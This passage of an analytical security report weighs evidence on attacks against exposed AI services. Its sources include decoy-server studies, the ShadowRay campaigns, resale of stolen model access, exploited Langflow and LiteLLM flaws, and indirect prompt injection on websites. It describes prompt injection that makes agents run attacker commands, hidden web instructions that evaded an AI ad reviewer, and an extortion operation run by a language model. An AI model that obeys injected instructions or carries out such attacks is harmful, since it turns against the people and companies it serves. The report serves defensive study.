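Most of the evidence about probing comes from honeypots, or decoy servers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions on the company's Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days. Their messages were harmless, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise thinks the sender was looking for badly configured gateways that would pass requests on to paid models. It calls the sender a professional threat actor, partly because both addresses had previously been used to exploit known vulnerabilities. That inference about intent is reasonable, but GreyNoise didn't see the sender use anyone's real server. It attributes another campaign in the same data to people who were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, so some of the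 sessions may not have been attacks.

A newsletter reported the finding under the title *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*. The word "targeting" is fair, but a reader could easily think it means someone was harmed.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a single server that imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks between May and July 2026. It answered every request from a stored set of replies and never ran a model or any code it received. It recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. The two most common types, requests for the list of models and for the front page, made up 64% of all requests.

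The serious part of the traffic was 601 requests from three addresses, about 2.5% of the total. They contained a program that would have searched the server for passwords and keys, and were aimed at LiteLLM, a gateway that can hold a company's keys for many model providers. Three days after the program first appeared, a second version arrived that could also search Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines, so somebody was evidently still developing it. Nobody used the keys that Hammouchi and Lenzini had planted as bait, but they hadn't put any where thieves collect leaked keys, and they don't treat the result as evidence that such theft is rare.

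Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow (a program for building AI agents), Ollama and several other services. It doesn't give the number of decoys or attacks, so its attack volume can't be compared with that of the other studies, but it describes what attackers did after getting in. Several attackers installed cryptocurrency miners. On LiteLLM, some read the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, which required knowing how LiteLLM works internally.

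Wiz also saw attackers use the model itself. They sent messages that made an agent run a command, which contacted a server they controlled, confirming that the attack had worked. Wiz calls this "blind prompt injection". It is closer to a direct jailbreak than to an instruction hidden in an email, because the attackers sent the messages themselves. Wiz didn't capture the messages and reconstructed their likely wording from the commands that ran. An outside tester could check for this flaw by trying to make an agent contact the tester's server with a harmless command, and could have caught Lenovo's flaw in a similar way, by waiting for a request to arrive.

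Large attack counts often come from very few people. TrendAI ran Langflow decoys from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 exploit requests from 70 addresses. About half of the requests came from three addresses and belonged to one family of mining software. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on another set of decoys, of which almost 3,000 belonged to one campaign to steal LiteLLM keys. Zenity also found a group that had run out of paid credits and was using a decoy as a backup model. Someone else used a decoy to power an AI agent that was attacking a French online shop, an attack that the owner of a real server would have paid for.

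### What a decoy can't record

A decoy records only the traffic that reaches it. Hammouchi and Lenzini say theirs can't observe tampering with software before anyone installs it, or an intruder's activity inside a victim's network. A decoy of the furniture shop's model server would record every stranger who asked for its models, but not a hidden instruction in a supplier's email, because it has no inbox and no staff. Decoy studies therefore favour the defenders of endpoint testing, because they collect attacks that arrive from outside, and an outside tester could imitate most of those.

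Decoys may also miss the more careful attackers. A server that replies from a stored list can't answer a new question correctly, so a suspicious visitor can expose it with a simple puzzle. GreyNoise's decoys received 2,024 messages asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". GreyNoise treats such questions as a way to identify the model, but they would also help identify a decoy that has no model.

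### Attacks on real systems

The clearest case of harm from an exposed AI service is ShadowRay, two attack campaigns against groups of machines running the program Ray. Anyone who can reach Ray's control page can submit a job, and Ray will run it without requiring a login. Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a vulnerability, because they designed the software for closed networks. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes the attacks that followed when operators put Ray on public addresses anyway.

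The attackers first sent many Ray servers a small job that told each server to contact an address they controlled. They then knew that any server that did so would run their commands. They used Ray's own scheduling to start mining programs on every machine in the group, and limited the programs to about 60% of the processing power to make the owners less likely to notice. One group of more than a thousand machines would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also stole credentials that gave full access to a company's production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers on the internet at more than 230,000, but some were decoys and only some of the rest were vulnerable or compromised.

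An exposure scanner could have found these servers, and Ray's developers offer a free tool for checking whether a cluster is open. The attackers used the same methods as testers. To confirm that an attack had worked, they used a free service that ProjectDiscovery runs for security testing.

A second kind of harm is reselling access to other people's models. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traces a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Scanners found open servers, and within two to eight hours machines linked to the marketplace tested whether the models worked and how good their answers were. The targets included customer-support chatbots without usage limits, so an attacker may want the furniture shop's assistant just as a free model.

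Cohen and Fogel say the 35,000 sessions their decoys recorded came from several groups, not just the marketplace. By late January, another group's search for MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic. They don't identify any company whose server the marketplace resold, so the evidence for a working business is better than the evidence about its victims. One of the two addresses behind most of the traffic GreyNoise recorded is in the block that Cohen and Fogel associate with the marketplace. That may connect the harmless questions GreyNoise recorded to the resale business, but a hosting company can rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers.

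Attackers began exploiting a flaw in Langflow about 20 hours after it was published. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let anyone run code on a Langflow server with a single request and no login. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the advisory appeared on 17 March at 20:05 UTC, and the first attack came at 16:04 the next day. Nobody had published a working exploit, but the advisory named the faulty endpoint and explained the mistake.

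Sysdig observed attacks on decoy servers that it set up after the advisory, although its headline says that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours". The first attackers only ran a test command, and someone began collecting passwords and keys from the decoys about five hours later. The attacks came from six addresses over 48 hours, but Sysdig suspects that one operator controlled four of them and that the other two were also linked. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March.

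The first attackers used Nuclei with a privately written template, so a fixed tool was enough to find vulnerable servers. The official Nuclei collection still had no template for the flaw when Sysdig published its account on 19 March. For at least a day or two, a company that relied on that collection could have scanned its servers and missed the flaw while attackers were scanning for it with the same program.

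An older Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, led to more serious harm. Sysdig describes an extortion operation, run entirely by a language model, that entered through an exposed Langflow server and then attacked the victim's production database. A scanner could have detected the flaw, but it could not have shown how far an intruder would get from there.

### How many AI vulnerabilities attackers use

Only a small share of recorded AI vulnerabilities has any public evidence of exploitation. Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, tracks more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs and puts the share at 4.2%. It counts 33 CVEs with such evidence, which would be 2.6% of 1,250, so it seems to have divided by the roughly 770 CVEs in the ten products it examined closely.

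The 33 also include flaws that attackers have not used. Expel's evidence includes published demonstration code and forecasts of the chance of an attack in the next 30 days. One of the flaws it counts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a forecast below 1%. For nine of the ten products, exactly three flaws have evidence, the same number Expel chose to describe, so the total may reflect the review's format more than attackers' behavior.

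Expel's figure of 44% for scanner coverage refers to three scanners, from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, that look for known vulnerabilities in a company's software. It does not cover prompt scanners or AI agents. Expel checked whether each vendor had published an identifier for each of a product's top three CVEs, so 44% apparently means four out of nine. The figure applies to Claude, Gradio, LangChain and OpenClaw. The average for all ten products was 60%, and for AI flaws in CISA's catalogue it was 94%. Expel left out Tenable's web application scanning, which would be more relevant to endpoint testing.

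CISA's catalogue is a stricter measure. Expel found eleven AI entries in it, less than 1% of the CVEs it tracks. Six are in Langflow and two in LiteLLM. An attacker can trigger at least six of the eleven by sending a request to a server. One of these, a missing object-level check in Langflow, let any logged-in user run another user's workflow. Attackers therefore use missing logins and also some flaws that a fixed scanner would probably not have found.

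The catalogue is incomplete, however. The flaw behind ShadowRay is not among the eleven, although attackers have used it since 2023. The Flowise flaw whose exploitation OWASP listed in its round-up is also missing. It is also difficult to tell which flaw an attacker used. TrendAI found that attacks on three Langflow CVEs look identical in network traffic, so an observer has to know which version the target was running.

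### Harm from flaws out of reach

Supply-chain attacks have caused harm that endpoint testing would not have prevented. One of the eleven entries in CISA's catalogue concerns malicious code in releases of Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws. A company that installed one of those releases had a serious problem even if none of its endpoints was open. The tampering with LiteLLM that affected Mercor was also a supply-chain attack.

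For indirect prompt injection, the evidence is mostly about attempts. To find out how far real attackers use it, Google looked for hidden instructions on the public web. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google drew on a store of two to three billion pages a month, focused on static websites, including blogs and forums, and left out social media. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that site owners and contributors, as well as attackers, can plant instructions, so not every one is hostile. A planted instruction also does nothing until a model reads and obeys it, which makes it closer to GreyNoise's probes than to ShadowRay.

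There is some evidence that attackers use indirect prompt injection. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that the security research group Unit 42 found 22 techniques on live websites, and what it called the first observed case of hidden instructions used to evade an AI system that reviews ads.

| Case | Evidence of use | Could outside testing have found the way in? |
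|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | Mining and stolen database credentials on real machines | Yes, with an exposure scanner |
| Extortion through Langflow | Attack on a victim's production database | Yes, because the flaw was already known |
| Resale of model access | A marketplace linked to tests of open servers | Yes, with an exposure scanner |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Keys taken from decoys, and CISA's listing | Yes, once a check for the published flaw existed |
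| Tampered Trivy releases | CISA's listing | No |
| Hidden instructions on websites | One observed case of evading an AI reviewer | Only if the tester could use the AI system that reads the page |

The table records more harm from flaws within reach, but that doesn't show they cause more harm overall. Attackers have good reasons to prefer them. One scan can find thousands of open servers, and an attacker can make money by mining cryptocurrency on almost any of them. An attack like EchoLeak takes much more work, and the vendor can fix the flaw for every customer at once.

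These attacks are also much easier to detect. Mining uses processing power that somebody pays for, and an extortionist has to contact the victim. An assistant that sends a confidential file to an attacker after reading an email may still give the employee an ordinary-looking answer. The data may leave from the vendor's machines, as it did with ShadowLeak, so the employer may have no record of the transfer. Companies that run hosted assistants can see more, but they don't have to publish what they find. Theft from an open database is hard to detect for similar reasons, so the lack of known misuse at DeepSeek is weak evidence that nobody copied the chats.

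Both explanations are probably true for indirect prompt injection, and the published evidence can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could use decoys here too, by giving an assistant an invented mailbox and planted keys, letting it read the public web and incoming mail, and recording whether anyone's instructions made it send the keys out. That would measure harm from hidden instructions more directly than counting the pages that contain them.
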